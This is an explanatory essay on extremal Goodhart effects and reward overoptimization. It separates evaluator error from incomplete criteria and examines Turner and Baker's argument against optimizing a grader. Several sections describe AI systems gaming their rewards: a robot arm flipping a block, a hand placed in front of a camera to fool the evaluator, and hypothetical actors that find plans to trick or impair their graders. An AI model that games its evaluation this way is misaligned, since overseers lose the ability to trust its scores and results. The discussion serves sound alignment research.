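# Extremal Goodhart effects when the proxy objective is computed exactly

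## Proxies, optimization and the extremal form of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once people optimize the measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it for purposes of control. Most people now know a looser version: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note that the term is used so broadly that its meaning is perhaps ambiguous. They use a narrower definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

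A proxy is any quantity that somebody optimizes in place of what they want. What they want is called the intent, or V, whether or not they have written it down. People use proxies because they usually cannot optimize the intent directly. For example, a developer who wants a language model to give good answers cannot specify "good" directly in a training program, and paying people to grade every answer costs too much, so the developer optimizes something cheaper. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists human annotations, labels from other AI models, and programs that check the output as the usual sources of proxies.

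A proxy can give every output the wrong score and still do no damage. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that exceeds the true quality of every output by the same constant. The ranking is still right, so choosing the top-scoring output also chooses the best one. A proxy does damage only if it ranks some worse outcome above a better one and some process searches for high scores hard enough to find that worse outcome.

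### Optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how hard a process searches for a high score. In the simplest case, best-of-k sampling, a model generates k candidate answers, an evaluator scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Raising k increases the pressure without changing the model, because the system chooses from more candidates.

Training applies more lasting pressure. Reinforcement learning scores the model's answers and adjusts its weights over thousands of rounds to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A developer can also search over the model's instructions without changing its weights. Wahi reports a production case in which a revised prompt raised a pass rate, as judged by another model, from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had come to include vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision at its real task, identifying defects,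 did not change.

Researchers often measure pressure by how far the optimized model has drifted from the original. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they come apart. For best-of-k sampling, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula

KL = log k − (k − 1)/k,

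which Wahi, citing later work, treats as an upper bound. A thousand candidates come to about 6 units and sixty thousand to about 10, so by this yardstick even a very large search stays fairly close to home. Reinforcement learning spends far more KL than best-of-k does for a similar gain. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the pressure of two different methods, though it works well for comparing runs of the same one.

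### Four mechanisms, and the extremal one

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. Basketball illustrates all of them. Height predicts basketball skill, so a team might use it as a proxy.

The regressional mechanism is the mildest. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal, such as noise. A team that drafts on height alone gets better players than one that drafts at random, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that it will be disappointed if it expects the general trend between height and ability to hold as strongly among the players it picked. The causal mechanism appears when someone intervenes on a proxy that does not produce the goal. For example, a coach who puts the players in high heels makes them taller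 without improving their play. In the adversarial mechanism, other agents exploit the proxy for their own aims, as when prospects who know that scouts like height overstate theirs.

Extremal Goodhart is the failure in which selecting for extreme values of the proxy leads to cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. The relationship observed in ordinary cases is different at the highest available proxy values. Very few ordinary cases have values that high, so they barely affect the correlation in the data, and the failure can't be predicted from it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. Either the proxy is too simple to capture the true relationship, or the relationship itself changes beyond some point.

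Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 2.72 metres. His height came from an overactive pituitary gland, and he had difficulty getting around. According to Swatman, in *On This Day in 1918*, an article for Guinness World Records, he had leg braces and a walking stick, and he died at 22 of an infected blister caused by a badly fitted brace. Yet a straight line through the heights and abilities of ordinary players would make him the greatest basketball player in history. Doctors could measure his height correctly to the centimetre, but it would still have misled a scout who used it to predict his ability.

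Demski and Garrabrant find this mechanism "especially scary" because the proxy may show no sign of trouble under weak optimization. They suggest that the four mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimization pressure increases: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. Solving the earlier ones is therefore poor evidence of having solved the later ones.

The online post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's regressional category does not resemble anything Goodhart was talking about, and that a definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves grant that their categories do not match the original discussion. The objection has some force, but it concerns how broadly to define Goodhart's law, and any reasonable definition includes the extremal mechanism.

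### Garrabrant's disc

Garrabrant also gave a small mathematical model of the extremal case. Scatter points on a plane. Each point is a possible outcome; its horizontal coordinate, C, is the proxy, and its vertical coordinate, V, is the goal. The points follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, a cloud that is densest at the origin, with a positive correlation between C and V, so the cloud leans upwards to the right. Then add a limit on what can exist. Only points inside a circle of radius r are possible:

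C² + V² ≤ r².

An optimizer draws k points and keeps the one with the highest C.

For small k, the winner lies somewhere on the right of the cloud, and its V tends to be high too because C and V are positively correlated. With more draws, the winner moves further right, and V keeps rising for a while. But V cannot exceed √(r² − C²), which falls to zero as C approaches r. With enough draws, the winner lies next to the rightmost point of the disc, where C = r and V = 0.

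To see where the turn occurs, suppose the correlation is 0.75, both coordinates have variance 1 before the circle cuts off the outlying points, and r is 2.5.

| Proxy value C | Draws needed, on average, for one point to exceed it | Average goal V at that C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 1.75 | 60 | 1.04 |
| 2.0 | 220 | 0.97 |
| 2.3 | 3,500 | 0.65 |
| 2.4 | 20,000 | 0.43 |
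| 2.5 (the edge) | no number suffices | 0 |

Without the circle, the average goal at each proxy value would be 0.75 × C, which rises without limit, and the only shortfall would be regressional. With the circle, best-of-7 gives an average goal of about 0.73, close to the 0.75 that the simple rule predicts, so the proxy appears to work well. The average goal peaks at around sixty draws, and by twenty thousand draws more than half the gain is lost. As the number of draws grows further, the average goal approaches zero, which is also the average V of a point picked at random.

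This harm depends a good deal on the shape of the boundary. Near the edge of the circle, the proxy C can increase only if the goal V decreases. If the possible points instead filled a square, with C and V each limited separately, the points with the highest C would still have a high average V, and strong selection would not cause this harm.

The disc is useful here because its proxy is computed exactly. The criterion, C, is the stated standard for judging results, and E is the score that an evaluator actually assigns. In the disc, C is a coordinate that the optimizer reads without error, so E = C at every point. There is also no adversary. So the first model of extremal Goodhart already had an exact proxy, and the whole loss comes from C and V being different quantities.

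### The same curve in language models

Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in language models. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large reward model, a network that scores answers, play the part of the human. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its verdicts, holding back the rest as a test set. They then optimized against the small models and watched the gold score. It went up at first and later came down. For best-of-k sampling, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

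R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. They had fitted this form on up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000.

They attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes answers away from the kind the small model was trained to judge. Simple regressional noise would slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it. Their interpretation fits the curve, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

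*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of human-style comparisons used to build the proxy. Its experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and far smaller proxies, closely match this law. Raising K increases the achievable gain until K reaches about log M. Beyond that point, raising it further brings no more gain and risks doing harm. Because the limit is logarithmic, doubling the useful KL divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons.

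That limit arises because a learned proxy predicts the gold score imperfectly. Both studies therefore concern an evaluator that can misjudge answers by the standard it is supposed to apply, and the disc has no such evaluator. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup omits a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend, and they list this omission as the main limitation of their work.

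### Rewards from checkers and rubrics

One way to avoid a learned proxy is to replace it with an automatic check, called a verifier. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released language models, introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR works like reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that a fixed checking function supplies the score instead of a reward model trained on human preferences. For a mathematics problem, the function extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For an instruction with a testable constraint, a short program tests the constraint. A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned 0, minus a penalty in either case for drifting from the starting model.

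Many tasks have no single right answer to compare with, and for these developers increasingly use rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, attach to each prompt a list of 7 to 20 criteria, each with a weight. A language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

E = (w₁a₁ + … + wₘaₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ),

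where a₁ to aₘ are the marks and w₁ to wₘ the weights. Suppose a medical question has one essential criterion with weight 1.0, one important criterion with weight 0.7 and one optional criterion with weight 0.3. An answer that meets the essential and the optional criterion scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. In a variant that did better overall in their tests, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single overall grade. RLVR is the special case of a rubric with one criterion that a program can check. The price of the added reach, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) puts it, is a strong dependency on the quality of whatever does the judging.

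Verifiable rewards remove reward-model error, but they can still be imperfect proxies, so Goodhart's law can still apply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the absence of this error as their key advantage over human feedback, and the only remaining failure it recognizes is an answer that passes the check without being correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, observes that such rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. For example, a reward for the right final answer does not assess the reasoning behind it, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes. Rubrics cover more aspects of quality, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that they are still proxies. When the Tülu developers weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting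 model, their models drifted further and typically had lower average scores across the full set of benchmarks, even though a fixed checking function computed the rewards.

In practice, checkers and judges also make mistakes of their own, so none of this settles whether strong optimization would still diverge from the intent if the evaluator applied its criterion perfectly and no input could fool it.

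## A wrong evaluator and an incomplete criterion

An evaluator's score can differ from what people want for two separate reasons. The evaluator may misapply its criterion, or the criterion may misstate what they want. With E for the score, C for the criterion and V for the intent, the total discrepancy is the sum of the two:

E − V = (E − C) + (C − V).

The term E − C is the evaluation error, and C − V is the criterion gap. An exact evaluator applies its criterion perfectly, so E = C on every input and the whole discrepancy is the criterion gap.

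Suppose a homeowner sends a robot to collect diamonds and writes a criterion that gives it one point per diamond. The homeowner also wants the house to stay standing, and would give up 1,000 diamonds to keep it, but did not think to write that down.

| Outcome | Score E | Criterion C | Intent V | E − C | C − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 diamonds, house intact | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 diamonds and 20 pieces of glass that the grader counts as diamonds, house intact | 23 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 0 |
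| 14 diamonds, some from inside the walls, house demolished | 14 | 14 | −986 | 0 | 1,000 |

Both bad outcomes score higher than the good one. A better gem detector would lower the score for the glass from 23 to 3, but it wouldn't change the score for the demolished house, because all 14 of those diamonds are real.

The two terms can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, so removing evaluation error does not always bring the score closer to the intent. Suppose readers want short answers, but the rubric omits brevity, and the judge marks long answers down anyway. The judge is misapplying the rubric, and the readers benefit. If the developers correct the judge, the evaluation error disappears and the answers get longer.

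Subtracting V from C assumes that both are on the same scale, which is a strong assumption. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that decision theorists normally treat a utility function as unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change what it represents. The figure of 1,000 in the table therefore depends on the choice to count V in diamonds. The distinction between an evaluation error and a criterion gap doesn't depend on that choice, because it can be defined by rankings. An evaluation error occurs when E and C rank two outcomes differently, and a criterion gap occurs when C and V do. E and C both rank the demolished house above the intact one, while V ranks it below, whatever the units.

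A criterion can fall short in several ways even when a computer calculates it without error. Neth's main case is a proxy that depends on only some of the features that matter, as the diamond count does. A proxy can also include every feature but combine them wrongly, for example by using x + y where the true value is αx + βy with unknown weights. Or it can track a different feature that people believe is correlated with what they care about.

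Both faults have occurred in real training runs. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over. The bottom face was in fact high, but the criterion was incomplete. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller criterion would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. In another experiment, the criterion was adequate but the human evaluator applied it wrongly. A system learning to grasp an object placed its hand between the object and the camera, which made the evaluator think it had succeeded.

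### Both faults inside extremal Goodhart

The distinction cuts across the usual definition of extremal Goodhart. One of the two causes that Manheim and Garrabrant give for it is a "change in regime", in which the proxy relates to the goal differently beyond some threshold a. Their simple model, in the present notation, is

V = E + x when E ≤ a, and V = E + y when E > a,

where x and y are different offsets.

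They illustrate this with two examples about wind. Some wind gauges read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for. Above that speed, the measured speed no longer relates to wind damage as it does in milder weather. The criterion here is the actual wind speed, and the gauge measures it wrongly, so this is an evaluation error.

The other example uses height as a proxy for wind speed. Wind speed varies with height differently inside the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, than above it. A person who chose ever higher sites in search of stronger wind would eventually leave that layer, and the relationship they relied on would no longer hold. This would happen even with a perfect altimeter because the problem is a criterion gap, whereas a better gauge would solve the problem in the first example.

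Manheim and Garrabrant group the two faults together because their statistical effect is the same, which is reasonable in a taxonomy of statistical failures. A record of scores and outcomes alone is therefore not enough to distinguish them, since a plot of E against V has the same bend at a in both cases. Telling them apart requires separate access to C, for example from a second gauge that works in high winds.

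Their other cause, model insufficiency, is harder to classify. An analyst might fit a low-degree polynomial to data because the higher-order terms are small in the observed range, and selection then moves to a region where those terms are large. The polynomial's failure there is an evaluation error if it estimates a quantity that the criterion names, and a criterion gap if the analyst's organization has adopted the polynomial as the criterion, although the scores are the same in both cases.

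### Wrong by what standard?

The difficulty with the polynomial is general, because every fixed function computes itself exactly. The grader that counts glass returns the numbers that a glass-and-diamond-counting function should return. Its output of 23 is a mistake only relative to the standard "one point per diamond", which comes from outside the grader. Without such a standard, every evaluator is trivially exact and all of E − V counts as criterion gap.

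Psychologists who study testing reached a similar view about test scores. Messick (1987) argued in *Validity* that justifying a test means justifying both how people interpret its scores and how they use them. On this view, a score is right or wrong only as an answer to the question someone takes it to answer. The source of the norm for judging a score depends on the kind of evaluator.

When the evaluator is a program with a written specification, the specification determines whether the program is correct. Suppose a mathematics checker compares answers as strings of characters, and so rejects "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". If the specification accepts any expression equal to the reference number, the program has a bug and E differs from C. If the specification requires a character-for-character match, the same code and verdict are correct, and the specification is too narrow.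 Developers who have no specification can declare that the code is its own specification, which makes the evaluator exact but moves all of its faults into the criterion gap.

When a judge applies a rubric, the norm is the meaning of the rubric's words, which competent readers mostly share. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. An automobile is clearly a vehicle, so a guard who admits one has made an error. Whether bicycles and toy cars count is debatable, so E − C has no definite value for them until somebody with authority decides what the rule covers.

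*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on legal rules that rely on proxies, observes that a vague rule is not necessarily a bad one. Whether it is bad depends on its purpose. If the park's managers only wanted to keep out diesel fumes, their ban on vehicles is overinclusive, because it also covers vehicles that emit none. If they wanted to stop loud music, it is underinclusive, because visitors can carry speakers in by hand. Both problems would remain even if a guard applied the rule flawlessly.

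The article gives a real case that comes close to an exact evaluator, in which a court correctly applied a criterion that no longer served its purpose. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law that put royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music. Its definition of a "digital musical recording" excluded anything stored on a computer hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied files from hard drives, the appeals court held that the law did not cover the player. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but they followed the text because it was plain.

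The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans accessing a computer "without authorization". Read literally, this makes criminals of people who share a password with a partner or look at social media at work. After several prosecutions based on readings of this kind, American courts adopted narrower definitions. Those prosecutions applied a bad criterion correctly if we accept the literal reading, but misapplied an acceptable criterion if we accept the narrower one. The more a reader interprets a rule by its purpose, the more of the total discrepancy counts as evaluation error rather than criterion gap. The same shift happens when a developer tells an AI judge to follow the spirit of a rubric, which moves C closer to V but makes it harder to check whether E = C.

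**A learned reward model.** This is the hardest case, because the model learns from human judgments and nobody wrote a criterion for it to apply. At least four things could serve as the norm:

- *The model's own output.* The model then never errs.
- *The verdicts that the human labellers would give.* The model errs when it predicts them wrongly.
- *The question that the labellers had to answer.* The labellers can then be wrong too.
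- *The developer's full intent.* The criterion gap is then zero by definition, and every fault is an evaluation error.

In the example of the hand in front of the camera, where the fault lies depends on the choice of criterion. If the criterion is the labeller's verdict, a reward model that gives the trick a high score has predicted that verdict correctly, and the fault is a criterion gap. If the criterion is whether the hand has grasped the object, the labeller and the model are both wrong. In the experiments described earlier, Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by stipulating that their large "gold" model was the standard, which gave the smaller models' errors a definite size.

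For ordinary reward models, the best choice of criterion is probably the question that the labellers had to answer. A labeller who saw the hand from another angle would withdraw the verdict, which suggests that the verdict was an attempt to apply the criterion rather than the criterion itself. However, some questions, such as "which answer is better?", are so broad that they barely differ from the intent. Nearly every fault in the reward model then counts as an evaluation error rather than a criterion gap.

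### Telling the two apart

A practical test is to show the disputed score, with all the facts, to the person who wrote the criterion. If they say that the criterion as written gives a different score, the problem is an evaluation error. If they say that the score follows from the criterion but the criterion is too narrow, the problem is a criterion gap. The homeowner would give the first answer about the glass and the second about the demolition.

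Another test is to improve the evaluation without changing the criterion. Developers can give the judge more time, a better view or a more accurate instrument, or add judges who apply the same criterion. If the score changes, the first evaluation was probably wrong. If every careful judge gives the same bad score, the criterion is at fault. This test does not rely on anyone's memory of what they meant by the criterion, but it misses errors that all the judges share.

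Both tests give unclear results when the designer never considered the case. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was learning to walk and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They trace such failures to assumptions that often "simply never occurred to the designer". The robot's score was correct if the criterion was distance travelled, but wrong if it was walking. A designer with only a rough idea of walking could honestly say either, and will be tempted in hindsight to say that the rule always excluded sliding. Writing the criterion down before optimization starts removes much of this freedom, but vague wording will still leave some cases unclear.

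The distinction is still useful despite these middle cases. Anyone who understands "one point per diamond" knows that it gives no points for glass, and on any ordinary reading it includes no penalty for damaging the house.

### Older forms of the distinction

Several fields have drawn a similar line, though not always in the same place. In testing, *Validity*, a chapter of the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, advises test developers to consider whether a test measures "less or more than its proposed construct", the construct being the ability or trait of interest. Measuring less is called construct underrepresentation. For example, a writing test that covers only spelling has a criterion gap even if every mark is correct. Measuring more is called construct-irrelevant variance, as when difficult wording makes a mathematics test partly a test of reading. This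 could be a criterion gap or a wrong evaluator. The marks are right if the criterion is the answer key, though the key is then a poor criterion for mathematical ability, and they are wrong if the criterion is mathematical ability itself.

In 2018, researchers at DeepMind distinguished three kinds of specification for an AI system. The ideal specification perfectly describes what the designers want, the design specification is what they actually use to build the system, and the revealed specification is what best describes how the finished system behaves. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three levels. One of its examples is language modelling, where predicting the next word is a powerful but far from perfect proxy for giving a sensible response.

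The ideal specification corresponds to V, and the difference between the ideal and design specifications is largely the criterion gap. Evaluation error has no obvious place in the scheme unless the design specification is split into the standard that the designers wrote and the scoring program that runs. The revealed specification concerns the trained system rather than its evaluator, and it can differ from the ideal because training failed, even when E = C = V.

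The closest match is in agency theory, the branch of economics that studies how an employer should pay a worker whose effort the employer cannot observe. *Performance Measure Properties* (2007) recounts that the original models dealt with noise, meaning luck and other influences outside the worker's control. Later models, in which the worker has several tasks, addressed distortion and manipulation. Gibbons and Kaplan, in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit the basic version of the two-task model to Feltham and Xie's 1994 paper on the "congruity" of performance measures. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two parameters, distortion and risk, which correspond roughly to the criterion gap and random evaluation error.

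Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out the mathematics. A worker chooses efforts a₁ and a₂ on two tasks. The worker's true contribution and measured performance are

V = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + ε and E = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + φ,

where ε and φ are noise. If φ is measurement error, then C = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus b for each unit of E, and effort costs the worker ½a₁² + ½a₂². A worker who doesn't mind risk chooses a₁ = g₁b and a₂ = g₂b. The bonus that produces the most total value is

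b = (|f|/|g|) cos θ,

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the vectors (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂), and θ is the angle between them.

This formula depends on the angle but not on the noise φ. The angle is zero when the measure weights the two tasks in the same proportions as the true contribution does. Suppose both tasks are equally valuable but the measure covers only the first, so that f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). The angle is then 45 degrees and the best bonus is 1. The worker puts one unit of effort into the first task and none into the second, for a net value of ½. Paying for the true contribution would have produced a net value of 1. In general, the best bonus achieves a share cos²θ of the possible value, and reducing the noise would not raise that share. This result assumes that the worker is indifferent to risk. A worker who dislikes risk has to be paid for bearing it, so noise has a cost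 as well.

Gibbons also reports Baker's argument that correlation is a poor guide to the quality of a measure. A division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose bonus depends on them has a reason to neglect the long run. The criterion gap can therefore be large even when E and V are highly correlated in past data.

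In the two-task model above, the worker ignores the unmeasured task but does not take effort away from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, let the tasks compete for the worker's time. In one of their models, a building contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities such as courtesy and care, which the homeowner cannot. The contractor is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and will divide them as the homeowner asks. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends all the hours on speed. The model assumes that a job done with no care is worthless, so the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

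The result is extreme because it assumes that the hours are perfectly interchangeable and the unmeasured task is indispensable. Under milder assumptions, competition between the tasks lowers the best bonus but doesn't always eliminate it. Still, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that paying nothing for a desirable activity can be optimal even when it can be measured with perfect reliability.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drill the basic skills that the tests cover. This is a criterion gap, because the scores could still measure those skills accurately. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 having given students the answers to a statewide test. Those scores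 were wrong even as a measure of basic skills, so this was an evaluation error. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite the case as an example of the distortions that testing can cause, but keeping the exam papers secure would have prevented the cheating without giving teachers any more reason to encourage curiosity.

Better measurement can even make the neglect worse. In the model in *Misaligned Agents* (2026), the best contracts put more weight on the aspects of a manager's work that the firm measures well, so the manager allocates too many resources to them. The firm can't fix this by paying more for the poorly measured aspects, because that gives the manager more reason to game those measures.

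## What is left when the evaluator cannot be fooled

In 2022 the AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued against building any AI system that aims for a high score from an evaluator. They expected a capable system of this kind to find inputs that fool the evaluator, however carefully the evaluator was built. Most of their argument concerns evaluation error. Examining the premises one at a time shows what would still hold if the evaluator made no mistakes.

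### The argument against optimizing a grader

Turner and Baker consider a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader, their word for the evaluator, scores them.

1. The actor's only aim is a high score from the grader.
2. The space of plans is vast. With ten possible actions at each step, there are already ten billion plans of ten steps.
3. No grader that people can build scores all of these plans correctly, so some bad plans get very high scores.
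4. A capable actor finds those plans, because they outscore every honest one.
5. The actor is therefore aligned to the grader's scores and not to the goal that the scores were meant to represent.

One illustration is a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. In one version, the boy comes to care about working hard and behaving well. In the other, he cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first nobody can tell the two boys apart. Then the second boy learns that his mother is attracted to the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that put her son near the gym, so he starts spending time there. If he became vastly more intelligent than his mother, he might discover a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard that sends her predicted rating into the millions. He would have no reason not to draw it, since her rating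 is all he wants.

Turner and Baker clarify that the argument concerns what a finished system pursues when it makes decisions, not the use of scores during training, which may or may not produce a system that pursues scores. The argument is also not about tampering, in which a system breaks into the computer that holds its grades. The grader need not physically exist. It can be a mathematical function that assigns to every possible plan the number of diamonds to expect from it. Turner later added that, for the argument to apply, the grader's output has to be the main or only thing the system optimizes. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun doesn't qualify, because they want to have fun and use the rating only to choose.

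### The optimizer's curse

The claim that a search will find overrated plans rests on a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, even if the estimates are right on average.

Suppose every plan would produce 10 diamonds, and the grader's estimate for each plan is equally likely to be 7, 10 or 13. The expected estimate for a single plan is 10. If the actor considers three plans and takes the one with the highest estimate, the chance that at least one is estimated at 13 is 19/27, and the winner's expected estimate is 12. With ten plans, the winner's expected estimate is 12.9. The winner still produces 10 diamonds, so the curse disappoints the owner but does no other harm.

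The curse does serious damage when a few estimates are wildly wrong. Suppose one plan in 10,000 fools the grader, scoring 100 but producing nothing, while the others behave as before.

| Plans considered | Chance that a fooling plan is among them | Average score of the winner | Diamonds it produces, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 13 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 21 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 68 | 3.7 |
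| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 100 | 0.0005 |

This fits Turner's remark that the curse comes in degrees. Someone choosing among three research projects may pick the wrong one because of a bad mood, but is unlikely to pick a disaster. A search over every possible plan is certain to include the plans on which the grader makes its worst errors.

The decision analysts who named the optimizer's curse proposed correcting for it by combining each estimate with prior knowledge of what plans are usually worth. Someone who knew that ordinary plans produce 10 diamonds would mark a score of 13 down to 10 and treat a score of 100 as a warning. Turner and Baker object that this works only if the prior is correct, and a wide enough search will find the plans for which it is wrong.

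### Which premises need a fallible evaluator

An exact evaluator (E = C) is a counterexample to the premise that every grader overrates some plans. The fooling plan in the table would score 0, and the highest-scoring plan would produce as many diamonds as its score. The other premises don't depend on the evaluator's errors. The actor can still care only about its score, and the space of plans is as large as before.

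The conclusion changes if the mother's ratings are never wrong about hard work. The boy who wants high ratings and the boy who wants to work hard would then choose the same plans, despite their different motives. Turner also objects, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, that the design sets one part of a system to trick another, which then has to work to avoid being tricked. That objection no longer applies either, because an exact evaluator can't be tricked.

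Suppose instead that the rare plan in the table, like the demolition of the house, really produces its diamonds but does enough damage to cancel out their value. An exact grader still scores it at 100. A search over 100,000 plans is as likely to find it as it was to find the fooling plan, and the owner ends up with as little. With an exact grader, a winning plan must really satisfy the criterion, but a plan that does so can still be bad.

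Exactness is not very realistic for the graders that Turner and Baker have in mind. Their grader scores a plan before anyone carries it out, so it could be exact only if it predicted every consequence correctly. A checker that scores finished work doesn't have to predict anything. Turner is 95% confident that graders will have high-scoring inputs unrelated to what people meant to grade, partly because real-world tasks are "non-crisp/non-syntactic". That reason doesn't apply to tasks such as checking a formal proof, where correctness depends only on whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

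Turner also accepts an exception that Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out. A grader could award 1 point for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one precisely described way, and 0 for everything else. No plan can fool this grader, but it can only reward behaviour that somebody has already specified. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* therefore makes the narrower claim that nobody knows how to write an objective for the real world whose highest-scoring plan does what people wanted and is one they couldn't have specified themselves. This claim doesn't mention errors, so it covers both a grader that misjudges plans and one that correctly applies an incomplete standard.

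### Counting diamonds in a hundred years

One of Turner and Baker's examples contains both faults. Their grader uses a world model to predict a plan's consequences 100 years ahead, then applies a simple function that counts the diamonds at that time. They suggest several ways a plan could score well without doing what the designers wanted. The world model may be wrong, in which case the search will favour the plans it is most wrong about. Or the easiest way to get a high count may be to have many diamonds at the moment of the count but not afterwards.

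Some invented numbers help to separate the two. Suppose the designers want diamonds that last.

| Plan | Predicted count in year 100 | Actual count in year 100 | Diamonds that last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady production | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Production that relies on a flaw in the world model | 8,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Diamonds that exist only for the count | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

The fallible grader picks the plan that relies on the flaw, and the designers get 200 diamonds instead of the predicted 8,000. A perfect world model would correct that score to 200. The search would then pick the temporary diamonds, which actually number 5,000 in year 100, and the designers would end up with none. With other numbers, fixing the model would have helped them. The search does not choose steady production in either case.

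Turner and Baker also suspect that the counting function is wrongly defined and gives its highest value to something other than diamonds. As with the polynomial discussed earlier, the kind of fault depends on the criterion the designers adopted.

Their other diamond graders fail through evaluation error. One is a group of enhanced humans who think about a plan for 5,000 years and then write down how many diamonds it will produce. Some plan might contain commands that impair their thinking and make them write down an enormous number. Another grader is the system's own learned concept of a diamond, which might respond most strongly to an object that isn't one. An exact count would remove both problems. Of the failures they list for diamonds, only the temporary diamonds, a good example of an incomplete criterion, would clearly remain. Their argument is therefore much stronger against fallible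 graders than against incomplete criteria.

### Are simple goals any easier?

Turner and Baker claim that a grader is no harder to exploit when the goal is simple than when it is complex. They say that a superintelligent actor searching over real-world plans would exploit the grader whether the goal was making diamonds, petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry or playing tic-tac-toe. Turner infers that making a grader robust takes a lot of work, whatever the goal is.

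Tic-tac-toe is the weakest example on the list. There are 255,168 possible games, and an ordinary computer can grade all of them correctly. A player who can only make legal moves cannot fool it. Fooling it becomes plausible if the player can also act outside the game, for example by interfering with a camera that reads a paper board. So the fixed loss seems to come from judging the physical world through sensors and forecasts rather than from grading itself, and an exact evaluator would avoid it.

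Another explanation for the trouble with simple physical goals is that a powerful system pursuing a short criterion in an open environment can disturb much that people care about but the criterion leaves out. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, the strawberry task is to duplicate one strawberry and then do nothing else. Counting strawberries is easy, but "nothing else" covers everything in the world that people don't want disturbed. That is about as hard to write down for a strawberry as for a diamond mine, because people's wishes about the rest of the world don't get simpler when the task does.

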